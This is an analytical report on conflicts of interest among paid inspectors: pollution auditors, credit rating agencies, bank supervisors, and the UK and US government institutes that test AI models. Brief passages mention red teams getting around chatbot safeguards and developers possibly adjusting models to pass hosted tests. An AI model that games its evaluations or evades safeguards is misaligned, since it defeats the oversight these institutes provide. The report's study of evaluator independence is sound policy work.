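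The higher fee gave auditors about 21,000 rupees more per plant, but measuring pollution properly added about 26,000 rupees in costs, so an auditor who did the work honestly could easily have earned less than before. The increase was therefore probably not much of a reward, and may have helped simply by making an honest audit affordable.

The experiment also didn't test whether industry can safely fund its own inspections, because the central pool consisted of money raised for the study. Gujarat's later reform comes closer to testing this. According to 3ie (2019), an organization that supported the study, the regulator approved random assignment, predetermined fees and re-checks by academic auditors in 2012, and put the changes into force in January 2015. J-PAL adds that plants pay a fixed fee and that software matches them with auditors, so neither the auditors nor the regulator's officials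 can influence the choice. Plants therefore fund the audits but can't use the money to reward a favorable report.

Duflo and colleagues estimated that the reforms cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, mostly from lower pollution, but they call these numbers far from definitive. They followed the plants for only two years, and warned that the people doing re-checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

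### Credit ratings after issuers began to pay

In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired its own auditor. The United States had put financial auditing under a new oversight board in 2002, but companies still chose their auditors. Credit rating agencies had become more dependent on the companies they rated.

Investors originally paid for ratings. John Moody sold the first ones in a printed volume in 1909, according to *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024). His firm, Moody's, started charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, and its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For the four years in between, both agencies rated the same bonds, but only Moody's charged the issuers.

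*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used this gap to study corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P changed its fees, it gave the same bonds lower ratings than Moody's did. Afterwards, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and the difference disappeared. The increase reduced the interest rate on the bonds by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, worth an estimated $51,000 a year in 1974.

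Changes in the economy can't easily explain why S&P's ratings rose to match Moody's after issuers started paying it. But the comparison doesn't show which ratings were correct. S&P might have been too harsh when investors paid, or issuers might have given it more information once they became clients. The best evidence for a conflict of interest is that S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers were likely to pay high fees or had more to gain from a better rating. Better information should have affected other bonds too.

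More recent research cited by Duflo and colleagues reached similar findings. Strobl and Xia compared an issuer-paid rating agency with an investor-paid one that rated the same companies. The gap between their ratings was larger where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake, as the model of the inspector would predict.

Defenders of issuer-paid ratings argued that no single fee was worth damaging an agency's reputation, since investors would ignore ratings they didn't trust. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* contrasts this argument with several studies which found that how agencies charge affects the ratings they give. Reputation may prevent an agency from giving every bond the top rating, but it's a weaker check on raising ratings by a fifth of a category, which investors would struggle to notice.

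### Shopping for a rating

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that arranged securitized debt could approach several rating agencies and hire the one that gave the best rating. This gave agencies a reason to be generous. Investors relied on the resulting top ratings, and many of the securities lost much of their value when the housing market collapsed.

Shopping for ratings can inflate them even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies each have a 20% chance of mistakenly rating a security too highly, and their mistakes are independent. If the bank needs only one good rating and can hide the others, investors will see an inflated rating whenever at least one agency overrates the security, which happens about 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). In practice, agencies often make the same mistakes, which would reduce the effect.

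In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the rating agencies that issuers would pay for ratings upfront. An agency no longer had to please a bank to collect the fee for the current deal, but it could still lose the bank's next deal. This resembles the fixed-pay reform in the table, which left most of the incentive to lie in place.

In 2010, the Senate backed a more radical proposal by Senator Al Franken, under which a board would assign an agency to produce the initial rating of each new package of securitized debt. The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, instead told the SEC to study the idea and then set up an assignment system unless it found a better alternative. The SEC published its study in December 2012 but never put an assignment system into force. The US has therefore never tested the approach that worked for pollution auditors in Gujarat on credit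 ratings.

Assigning rating agencies by lottery might have worked less well than it did for pollution audits. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that shopping for ratings encouraged agencies to inflate them, but argues that removing this incentive wouldn't be enough to make ratings accurate. An agency with guaranteed work may have little reason to improve poor methods, and if all the agencies underestimate the same risk, a lottery among them would still produce bad ratings. Ratings are also harder to check, because a forecast takes years to test, whereas an engineering college could repeat a pollution reading within days.

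### A supervisor that banks could choose

Government supervisors can face similar pressure. The Office of Thrift Supervision was a federal agency that oversaw American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which specialize in mortgages. It depended on fees from those firms. The largest, Washington Mutual, paid at least $30 million a year from 2003 to 2008, or 12% to 15% of the agency's revenue, according to The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision*. Washington Mutual had about $300 billion in assets when it collapsed in September 2008. It was the largest bank failure in American history.

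The leniency of the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) mostly affected what it did about the problems it found at Washington Mutual, rather than whether it found them. Between 2004 and 2008, its examiners identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank and its subprime lender, Long Beach, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. The agency asked the bank to fix them, but in 2005 the lead examiner wrote that it was hard to justify more than "constantly nagging" the bank while it wasn't losing much money. OTS officials didn't discuss enforcement among themselves until 2008. The agency took its first formal enforcement action on September 7 of that year, 18 days before the bank closed (Levin 2010, *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin*).

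In a 2007 email the agency's director, John Reich, called Washington Mutual's chief executive "my largest constituent". Reich later told the Senate that the word was a habit from working on Capitol Hill. The email suggests he saw the bank as someone to serve, but it doesn't show that he was thinking about fees. The subcommittee blamed the lack of enforcement mainly on discouraged examiners, a culture of deference to bank managers, and a readiness to overlook risk while profits were good. It concluded only that conflicts of interest "may have also tempered" the agency's willingness to act.

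OTS also failed to restrain other lenders, including IndyMac and Downey, which both collapsed in 2008. If OTS had been lenient only because of Washington Mutual's fees, it would probably have been stricter with thrifts that paid less. A general belief in light regulation fits this pattern better, although fear of losing any of its thrifts could also have made OTS lenient with them all.

Banks could switch supervisors by changing their charter, the license under which they operate. In March 2007 Countrywide, a giant mortgage lender, turned its national bank into a thrift. Its supervision moved from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). A press investigation, *Regulator failed to rein in banks' risky practices* (2008), reported that OTS had promised more flexible oversight of Countrywide's mortgage lending.

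Countrywide gave more ordinary reasons for converting to a thrift. According to National Mortgage News' *Countrywide Plans Thrift Conversion*, it wanted "a single primary" regulator, and its chairman thought the new charter suited a company focused on real estate. But HousingWire reported that OTS also required smaller capital reserves. Under its previous supervisors, Countrywide had to record an immediate charge when it eased the terms of a loan, whereas OTS could let it avoid the charge if the collateral was still strong. Both the single regulator and the looser rules could have attracted the company.

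A supervisor can feel this pressure even if no bank leaves, as long as it believes an unpopular decision might drive away a bank and its fees. The Center for Responsible Lending's *Neglect and Inaction* argued in 2009 that OTS and the OCC had come to see banks as customers for this reason. The center was campaigning for a new consumer protection agency at the time, so it had an interest in making the existing regulators look bad. Congress abolished OTS in the Dodd-Frank Act.

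The effect of fees on supervision is hard to isolate because big banks pay more and are also more complicated, more profitable and better connected. This problem affects both the Washington Mutual case and broader research such as *Funding and Incentives of Regulators* (Kisin and Manela, 2014). A supervisor may defer to a large bank because it needs the bank's fees, or because the bank's managers seem to know more than the supervisor's own staff.

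*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) studied American banks that federal and state supervisors took turns examining on a schedule fixed by law. The banks couldn't choose their examiner, and both supervisors applied the same rules. According to the summary in Seru's *Regulatory Capture in Banking and Consequences for Financial Market Regulation*, federal supervisors downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. Differences between the banks can't explain that gap, but fees aren't necessarily the cause, since state and federal supervisors can also differ in their resources and in how much they worry about the local economy.

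### Choosing, leaving and checking

The source of an inspector's money seems to matter less than whether the inspected firm can use that money as leverage. Drug companies supply most of the FDA's drug review budget, but none of them can take an application to a rival agency. Washington Mutual supplied a much smaller share of the Office of Thrift Supervision's budget, but a bank could switch regulators by changing its charter.

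Frontier developers usually have leverage over private evaluators because they both choose and pay them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's arrangement with the consultancy Accenture as an example. The paper compares such evaluations to issuer-paid ratings and proposes a compulsory pooled fund with an administrator who would assign the evaluators.

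Even without such a fund, a rule against hiding unfavorable reports would reduce shopping for favorable ones. The rule could require developers to register each outside evaluation before it starts and later disclose whether the evaluator finished it. Readers could then tell whether a published report was the only one or one of several. The rule wouldn't stop an evaluator from being generous to win repeat business, but it would keep a developer from secretly picking the report whose honest mistakes favor it.

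A company can still stop working with a publicly funded evaluator. The British AI Security Institute charges developers nothing, yet Anthropic could release Mythos 5.1 without submitting it. In the inspector model, V would then be the value of access to the company's next AI system rather than future profit. Fixed pay would not remove the incentive to protect that access, but a legal right to test the next system would make p and q equal.

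Random assignment needs several competent evaluators to choose from, and AI may have too few in some specialties. Switching evaluators also wastes time if each has to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in complicated settings, which would also suit AI. A developer could keep the same randomly chosen evaluator for two or three years but couldn't reward it with a renewal.

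Whoever controls the assignments can also bias them, for example by sending a national champion's models to the most lenient evaluator. Gujarat's software limits this risk because officials can't choose the auditor either. An AI scheme could similarly use a lottery among qualified evaluators and require officials to publish their reasons whenever they override the result.

AI models should in some ways be easier to re-check than factories. Pollution changes from day to day, but a second team can test the same version of a model if the developer keeps a copy. The second team can repeat the original tests to catch careless or invented results, then try its own methods to see whether the first team stopped testing too soon.

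The second team also needs its own right of access. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, was Washington Mutual's backup supervisor and stood to lose heavily if the bank failed. But as Levin describes, OTS refused to let the FDIC join an examination, denied its examiner access to the bank's data, and for several months wouldn't give him a place to work there. The FDIC downgraded the bank on its own authority on September 18, 2008, and OTS followed the same day, a week before the bank closed.

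## The UK AI Security Institute

British taxpayers fund the AI Security Institute, but it still needs developers' permission to test their unreleased models. This makes it a good case for examining how much independence public funding provides.

The institute's access to companies' AI models began at a Downing Street meeting in May 2023, when Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, persuaded the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to let his government test new models before release, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). That November he turned a small government task force into the institute.

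### Budget and place in government

The institute is a directorate, a unit of a government department rather than a separate public body. Until July 2026 it belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, then broke up that department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

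The Cabinet Office also took over AI strategy and the job of getting the civil service to use AI. The old department had also combined those jobs with testing, so the tension between promoting AI and finding fault with it isn't new. But the institute is now closer to the prime minister, so each has more chances to influence the other.

The AI Security Institute says it receives £66 million per financial year, with long-term commitments. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 New York Times article published in The Star, puts the government's total backing at £360 million, far more than the American center gets. In October the government promised another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which is nearly two years' funding at £66 million a year.

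AI developers can't cut the institute's funding after a harsh report. The institute also has priority access to public computing power worth more than £1.5 billion, so its research doesn't have to run on computing donated by companies. Its researchers can also begin projects that take years, such as large experiments on how AI models change people's political opinions.

Multi-year funding gives the institute weaker protection from ministers, who can still replace its director, change its priorities or refuse its next funding increase.

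### Access to models

Officials learned early that funding didn't give them much leverage over developers. In 2023 the government asked for the models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. With the weights, testers could have run the models on government computers and studied their inner workings. The companies would not consider handing them over, since the weights were their most valuable property and other governments would have asked for them next. Officials dropped the request once they realized they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface. TIME reports that they thought staying on good terms with the companies was more important.

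A company that hosts the tests could watch them and adjust its model to pass. The institute and the companies therefore agreed that companies would not keep logs of the tests or require individual testers to identify themselves. The institute largely has to trust the companies not to keep logs. Anonymity may also reduce the risks of staff moving between the institute and the companies, because a company can't easily reward or punish a tester whose name it doesn't know.

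Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, said in 2025 that tests could identify dangers but not rule them all out. He thought that some of the experiments needed for more confidence could happen only inside the companies, and that the institute might ask for model weights again. More public money could pay for a team able to study the weights, but it wouldn't oblige any company to hand them over.

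The institute's access to models can also change without any change in its funding, as it did in 2026. In April the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, by September it had lost early access to Mythos 5.1 and, reportedly, to Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models, which Anthropic and OpenAI launched on September 22. The White House wanted American agencies to have access first, and a larger British budget would not have changed that.

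Some of the institute's work doesn't depend on anyone's permission. It can test "open-weight" models, for example, because anyone can download them. It found that recent Chinese open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute also tests closed models after their release. It can still use these tests to warn the public, but they come too late to affect the decision to release.

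Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute should do more research and help Britain's private AI testing firms to grow, so that it relies less on early access. The research would reduce its dependence on developers. However, promoting British testing firms would create a new conflict of interest if the institute also had to judge how good those firms were.

### Staff, pay and departures

The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff. Besides OpenAI, Irving had worked at Google DeepMind and Google Brain, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher* (2024). Jade Leung, who became chief technology officer, had led OpenAI's governance team.

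Staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year. Technical salaries combine a civil service base with a "talent allowance". According to The Star, many staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some called a "tour of duty".

If all 100 technical staff earned the maximum salary, their salaries would cost £14.5 million, or about 22% of the £66 million annual budget. Even after adding pensions and other staff, the institute could probably afford to pay its best researchers more. The civil service's view of acceptable pay is more likely to be the limit, so more funding may not solve the recruitment problem.

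Low pay can both strengthen and weaken the institute's independence. People who turn down far higher pay at AI companies to work in government have shown that they care about something besides money, which should make them harder to influence. But the companies' offers may still be open when they leave, and testers who plan to stay for only a few years have less time to build a career that doesn't depend on the industry.

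The best-documented departures are those of senior people, and they mostly stayed close to government:

- Oliver Ilott, the founding director, won promotion within the science department, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. He now leads the government's new AI Taskforce, as reported in Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).
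- Adam Beaumont, the interim director who followed him, came from the intelligence agency GCHQ and returned there in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).
- Leung gave up her full-time roles at the end of September. She became the institute's vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

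The AI Security Institute now lists Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director, without giving their next jobs.

None of the first three went to a developer. But Ilott and Beaumont were officials, and their skills would be less useful to a developer than those of a specialist in breaking safeguards. Outsiders would need to know where technical staff go, and which models they worked on before leaving, to learn whether the movement of staff between the institute and developers affects testing. The institute could publish yearly totals of departures by type of new employer without naming anyone.

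### Ian Hogarth's conflict-of-interest agreement

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and early backer of Anthropic, has led the institute's work as chair since June 2023, when it was a task force. *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology last updated in February 2025, sets out the terms he agreed with the department's top civil servant. The register lists his term as ending in December 2025, but he was still chair in May 2026.

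Officials decided that four of Hogarth's investments, in Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI, fell directly within the institute's scope. He sold the first three. He also sold his stake in Faculty, which officials had not considered a conflict. That was prudent, since Cavanaugh and Camilleri count Faculty among the firms that have grown up around the institute. Hogarth no longer made money when the companies he had sold did well, but selling could not remove any friendships with their founders or an early backer's wish to see his judgement proved right.

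Unusually, Hogarth received what the shares were worth when he became chair in June 2023, not what they were worth when he sold them, so he had no reason to delay selling or to favor the company in the meantime. He called the decision "expensive". Investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 its value was reportedly heading for $900 billion.

In that example, the buyer would get the other $1 million. The buyers' identities matter because a sale to a close business partner would leave some of the conflict in place. The register doesn't name the buyers. Nothing suggests that Hogarth's sales were improper, but disclosing their names would let outsiders check.

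He kept his shares in Stability AI but arranged to receive no personal financial gain from them. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell, so keeping them may have been the practical choice. The arrangement removes the hope of profit, but the register doesn't list who would receive any proceeds. If he could choose the recipient, he might still care how much the shares were worth.

Hogarth also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest. As the register describes it, the agreement doesn't cover decisions about which models to test or what to publish. Those decisions matter more to a developer than a contract to supply the institute.

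Hogarth's remaining outside work creates a harder problem, because advance knowledge of what AI models can do is valuable to an investor. He is still a general partner at Plural, an investment firm, and in early 2025 he also chaired the company Phasecraft and held several other directorships. He agreed not to share confidential information with his outside interests, and to take no part in Plural's decisions to buy or sell companies directly within the institute's scope. The terms also bar him from having a direct financial interest in such companies, except for a small, passive interest through a shared fund.

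The phrase "directly within scope" leaves out some conflicts of interest. Plural might, for example, consider investing in a startup that sells software for drafting contracts. The institute doesn't test such products, so Hogarth could take part in the decision. But he might know that an unreleased model does the same job better, and he couldn't ignore that when giving his opinion. He could keep his promise of confidentiality and still make a better investment because of his public job. The institute's scope can also change, so an investment that officials cleared in 2023 may need another review later.

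The agreement is strict about the largest conflict of interest, Hogarth's stake in a company the institute tests. For his other investments, it relies more on trust and on how officials define the institute's scope. The agreement covers only Hogarth, as chair, but researchers who join from an AI developer may also own shares in that company, since AI companies often pay staff partly in shares. Researchers also have more direct influence over a test than the chair does.

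### Joint research and company money

The institute also does research with companies whose models it tests. It recently announced a new memorandum of understanding with Google DeepMind on research. Joint research can teach the institute's staff things about a model that they would never learn from its answers. But it could create the kind of closeness that the FDA had with Biogen over Aduhelm. Assigning different people to the joint research and the testing would reduce this risk, if the institute has enough specialists.

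It isn't clear how much the institute learns from these relationships. It says that its work with companies gives it privileged access to how they develop their models and lets it support their decisions about safety. The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers don't receive information about how companies train and create the top models. Both accounts could be accurate if companies describe their general approach but withhold the details. In that case, the companies still decide what the institute learns.

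Company money could also come in through research grants. The institute says it can mobilize more than £15 million for outside researchers. One of its funds, the Alignment Project, supports research on making AI systems behave as intended. A developer that contributed to such a fund might influence which questions receive funding, and researchers hoping for another grant might hesitate to criticize that developer, even though it would not be paying the people who test its models. The institute can limit these risks by publishing every contribution and letting only people without ties to contributors choose the projects.

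The government has accepted company support on a larger scale for a new national AI Biosecurity Lab, which had its own allocation in the October Budget. The lab will get £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in technology credits, according to Radar Digital's *UK announces £600 million for AI and biosecurity* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will supply the credits.

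If OpenAI and Anthropic give the full £200 million, they will provide two-thirds of the lab's resources. The true cost to them may be well below that, because each company sets the price of its own services. The arrangement gives them no direct control over the institute's budget, but the ministers responsible for the institute would have more to lose from a dispute with either company.

### Critical findings about partners

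The best evidence of the institute's independence is that it criticizes companies whose cooperation it needs. By May 2026 it had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Its "red team", which simulates attacks, took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. In earlier joint tests, the British and American institutes found that people could "routinely" get around safeguards in a version of Claude.

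These findings rule out the crudest kind of capture, in which an evaluator never embarrasses the companies it depends on. They are weaker evidence against subtle bias, because if every model has serious flaws, reporting them doesn't put any one company at a disadvantage. Companies also benefit from learning how people could break their safeguards. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, says companies try to fix the problems and report back.

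Reports on what models can do are even harder to interpret, because a finding that a model is unusually good at hacking is both a warning to the public and an advertisement for the model. In April the institute published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely.

A company would suffer more from a report that it had ignored a warning, or that its model was much less safe than a rival's. According to TIME, the institute often doesn't disclose its test results or whether companies acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. Security is a weak reason to hide whether a company fixed a serious flaw before release, at least once the flaw is no longer dangerous. The institute could publish, for each model, how many serious problems it reported and how many the company fixed before launch.

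The institute tested Google's Gemini Ultra before its release and found no significant new risks, according to people who spoke to TIME. The public learned of the test only from the magazine, even though the result would have been good publicity for Google. This fits a general habit of confidentiality better than a policy of hiding unfavorable results.

Critics worry more about the institute's overall role than about false reports. TIME suggests that the institute can be seen as a "taxpayer-funded helper" to rich companies that release risky products whenever they like. The British government also has economic reasons to stay on good terms with these companies.

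The institute's leaders argue that governments need their own experts, with access to the models, to make good decisions about AI. Without the institute, Britain would have to rely on what developers chose to reveal. Leung has argued that only governments have the legitimacy to make such decisions for the public. Irving conceded that a friendly relationship with companies "is hard to avoid" in a purely voluntary system. Both sides' arguments therefore support giving the institute a legal right of access.

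### Independence from ministers

Ministers have changed the institute's direction at least once. In February 2025 the government replaced "Safety" in the institute's name with "Security", and the institute set up a team on criminal misuse and worked more closely with the national security agencies. The Ada Lovelace Institute expressed disappointment, while Hogarth said that security had always been the focus, according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. The change concerned which risks the institute studies, which ministers can legitimately decide.

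The institute's leaders often advise the government as well. Until September 2026 Leung was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, and ministers praised her for helping to set up "AI Growth Zones". Henry de Zoete, who became director in August, had been a political adviser to the Conservative minister Michael Gove and digital director of the Vote Leave campaign. *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (Trendall, 2026) reports that he became the government's part-time adviser on AI and investment in March. A Labour government gave him both recent jobs, so party loyalty is unlikely to bias him. But someone who has advised on attracting investment may be especially aware that a harsh report could cost the country investment.

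Pressure from ministers could also make the institute too alarmist. On November 30, 2026, Burnham called for an international agreement on keeping humans in control of AI. The same day, at his request, the institute published a letter that had briefed him on the growing risks, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The letter, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), came from de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the institute's chief strategy officer. They warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

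The warning may well be right, and publishing it let other experts judge it. But it also supported the prime minister's campaign, and an institute whose budget grows with concern about AI has its own reasons to emphasize danger. A finding that embarrassed the government, such as a serious flaw in a model that the Cabinet Office was introducing across the civil service, would be a harder test of the institute's independence. A written rule that the director decides what to publish, with an outside reviewer for anything withheld on security grounds, would make it harder for ministers to suppress such a finding.

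## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

Like the British institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is publicly funded. In 2026 its new director lost the job within days, and White House officials reportedly ordered the center to stop publishing its evaluations. These events show more clearly than the British case how little public funding protects an evaluator from the government that funds it.

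### Three names in three years

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Joe Biden's direction. It placed the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards. Elizabeth Kelly became the first director in February 2024, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*.

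In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards" (quoted in Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The center's work seems to have changed less than the administration's rhetoric. In July 2026, two people familiar with the center said it was still testing frontier models and doing research as it had under Biden, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

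President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. The center's latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), reflects this change and appeared in official documents by October 2026.

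The center is still formally part of NIST. It appears as such in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which came out in October, and in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which announced a draft guide on November 24. NIST's director runs the center as acting head, so the Associated Press story carried by ABC News overstates its autonomy by calling it "an independent division" of the Commerce Department.

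The center's official mandate also creates a conflict of interest, even if nobody pressures its staff. NIST says the center will evaluate American models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The center must also guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and help ensure American dominance of international standards. A report that an American model is dangerous could strengthen a foreign government's case for regulating it.

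### The budget

Press reports put the center's annual budget at either $10 million or $15 million, depending on whether they count a loan. Congress voted $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The $15 million figure comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants the center to grow. It includes half of a $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund, which the center could spend over fiscal 2025 and 2026.

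Comparisons with Britain differ because they use different figures for the center's budget. The Associated Press puts that budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's, while Transformer says the British institute has almost six times as much. Eight times $10 million is $80 million, and six times $15 million is $90 million, so the British budget is roughly the same in both comparisons.

The smaller figure better reflects what the center can rely on, because the loan covers only two years. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and other expenses. At that rate, $10 million would pay for about 28 people if the center spent nothing on computing power.

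Several people in Congress and the administration want to spend more:

| Annual amount | What it represents |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Money voted by Congress for fiscal 2026 |
| $15 million | The same, plus half of the loan |
| $20 million | A House bill to establish the center in law |
| $26 million | IFP's estimate for a center that does only the basics |
| $27 million | The president's budget request for fiscal 2027 |
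| $84 million | IFP's estimate for a center that can do everything asked of it |
| $100 million | What the House bill's sponsor thinks the center will need |

The sponsor is Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, said she would have supported $100 million. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the committee that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources", because experts can easily earn more in the private sector. He wants the center to recruit talented people for "tours of duty".

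OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. It could want this without expecting gentle treatment, because a developer benefits when skilled testers find a flaw before criminals do. A developer may also prefer a well-funded center that can't block releases over a regulator that can. Congress appropriates the center's money, so OpenAI can lobby for a larger budget but couldn't withdraw the funds after a bad test result.

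The proposed EPIC Act would create a NIST Foundation, a nonprofit through which industry and philanthropies could support NIST bodies, including the center. IFP recommends using the foundation for fellowships and partnerships, but says Congress should still pay for the core work. A developer that paid for fellowships could gain influence over who entered the field and what they studied. The foundation could reduce that risk by pooling donations and keeping donors out of selecting fellows.

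The administration could raise the center's budget without Congress. NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion, and IFP estimates that the agency's leaders have considerable freedom over roughly 70% of it. They could double the center's $10 million budget by moving just over 1% of the money they have that freedom over. Other agencies could also pay the center for evaluations or lend it staff. These options would be quick, but the officials who granted the extra money or staff could withdraw them as quickly, perhaps after an unwelcome finding.

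### Collin Burns and Chris Fall

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, to direct the center. He was out of the job within days, and accounts of what happened conflict.

According to MeriTalk's summary, The Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. Transformer says the White House removed him four days into the job, partly because it was hostile to Anthropic. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had declared it a "supply chain risk to national security".

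Commerce's account is milder. An official told Mitchell the department had decided to "move in a different direction", and her sources said Burns was still going through onboarding when the department picked someone else. The accounts differ on whether Burns had started and who made the decision. Commerce gave no reason for the change, so its account doesn't contradict the Post's explanation.

An official's ties to a former employer can create a conflict of interest. Burns might have owned shares in Anthropic or OpenAI, hoped to return to one of them, or wanted his friends' work to do well. The usual remedies are divestment, where the official sells the shares, and recusal, where someone else makes decisions about the company. British officials used both to manage the conflicts posed by Ian Hogarth's investments.

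Recusal would have taken Burns out of many of the center's most important decisions. The center had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic since the Biden administration, and in May it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). If Burns had recused himself from decisions about both former employers, a deputy would have had to handle two of these five companies, and Burns would still have set the methods and priorities for testing all of them. A government could reasonably decide that someone with so many conflicts shouldn't lead the center, even if he could work there in another role.

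But the objection to Burns seems to have been political, because it reportedly focused on one company, Anthropic, that was in a dispute with the administration. Burns could not have removed that objection by selling shares, and neither Commerce's statement nor MeriTalk's summary of the Post's account mentions shares or recusal. If officials had been worried about ties to industry in general, we would expect them to object to OpenAI as well, and to other staff who came from developers. Yet Paul Christiano, who used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI, was still the center's head of AI safety in July. The comparison is imperfect, because Christiano wasn't the director and had been in government longer.

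An elected administration may want a director it trusts. But rejecting someone because of a former employer's politics can make recruiting harder in a field where so much of the expertise comes from a few companies. Other researchers at Anthropic now have a reason not to apply, and researchers elsewhere may wonder whether their own company will fall out with the White House next.

The episode could also bias the staff who remain. They may worry that a favorable finding about Anthropic will look disloyal, while a harsh one carries little risk. If so, the center would be harsher, relative to the British institute, on Anthropic's models than on other companies' models. Nobody has shown that this happened, and outsiders can't check without published results from both institutes.

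Commerce replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned after about three months. According to Axios' *Scoop*, a Commerce official said his appointment was always meant to be temporary. But in April a department spokesman had introduced him as "the next Director", and the statement, as Mitchell quotes it, does not mention a temporary role. Commerce may have changed its plans or just omitted that detail. There is no good evidence that Fall left over a test result.

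Arvind Raman, NIST's director since June 30, took over as acting head while continuing to run the rest of NIST. Commerce expected to name a permanent head within weeks of Fall's resignation but had not done so by early November. A temporary leader may find it harder to resist political pressure or make lasting commitments.

### The halt in publication

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency (CISA) to create a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. It also called for a voluntary framework under which companies could give the government access to models up to 30 days before a wider release.

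A week later, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model evaluations while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the report, which relied on unnamed sources and identified Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials responsible. A White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda, but didn't address the reported instruction.

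The center was to keep evaluating models and working with other agencies, so the reported pause mainly affected outsiders. Some officials thought the executive order had assigned a new group work the center was already doing.

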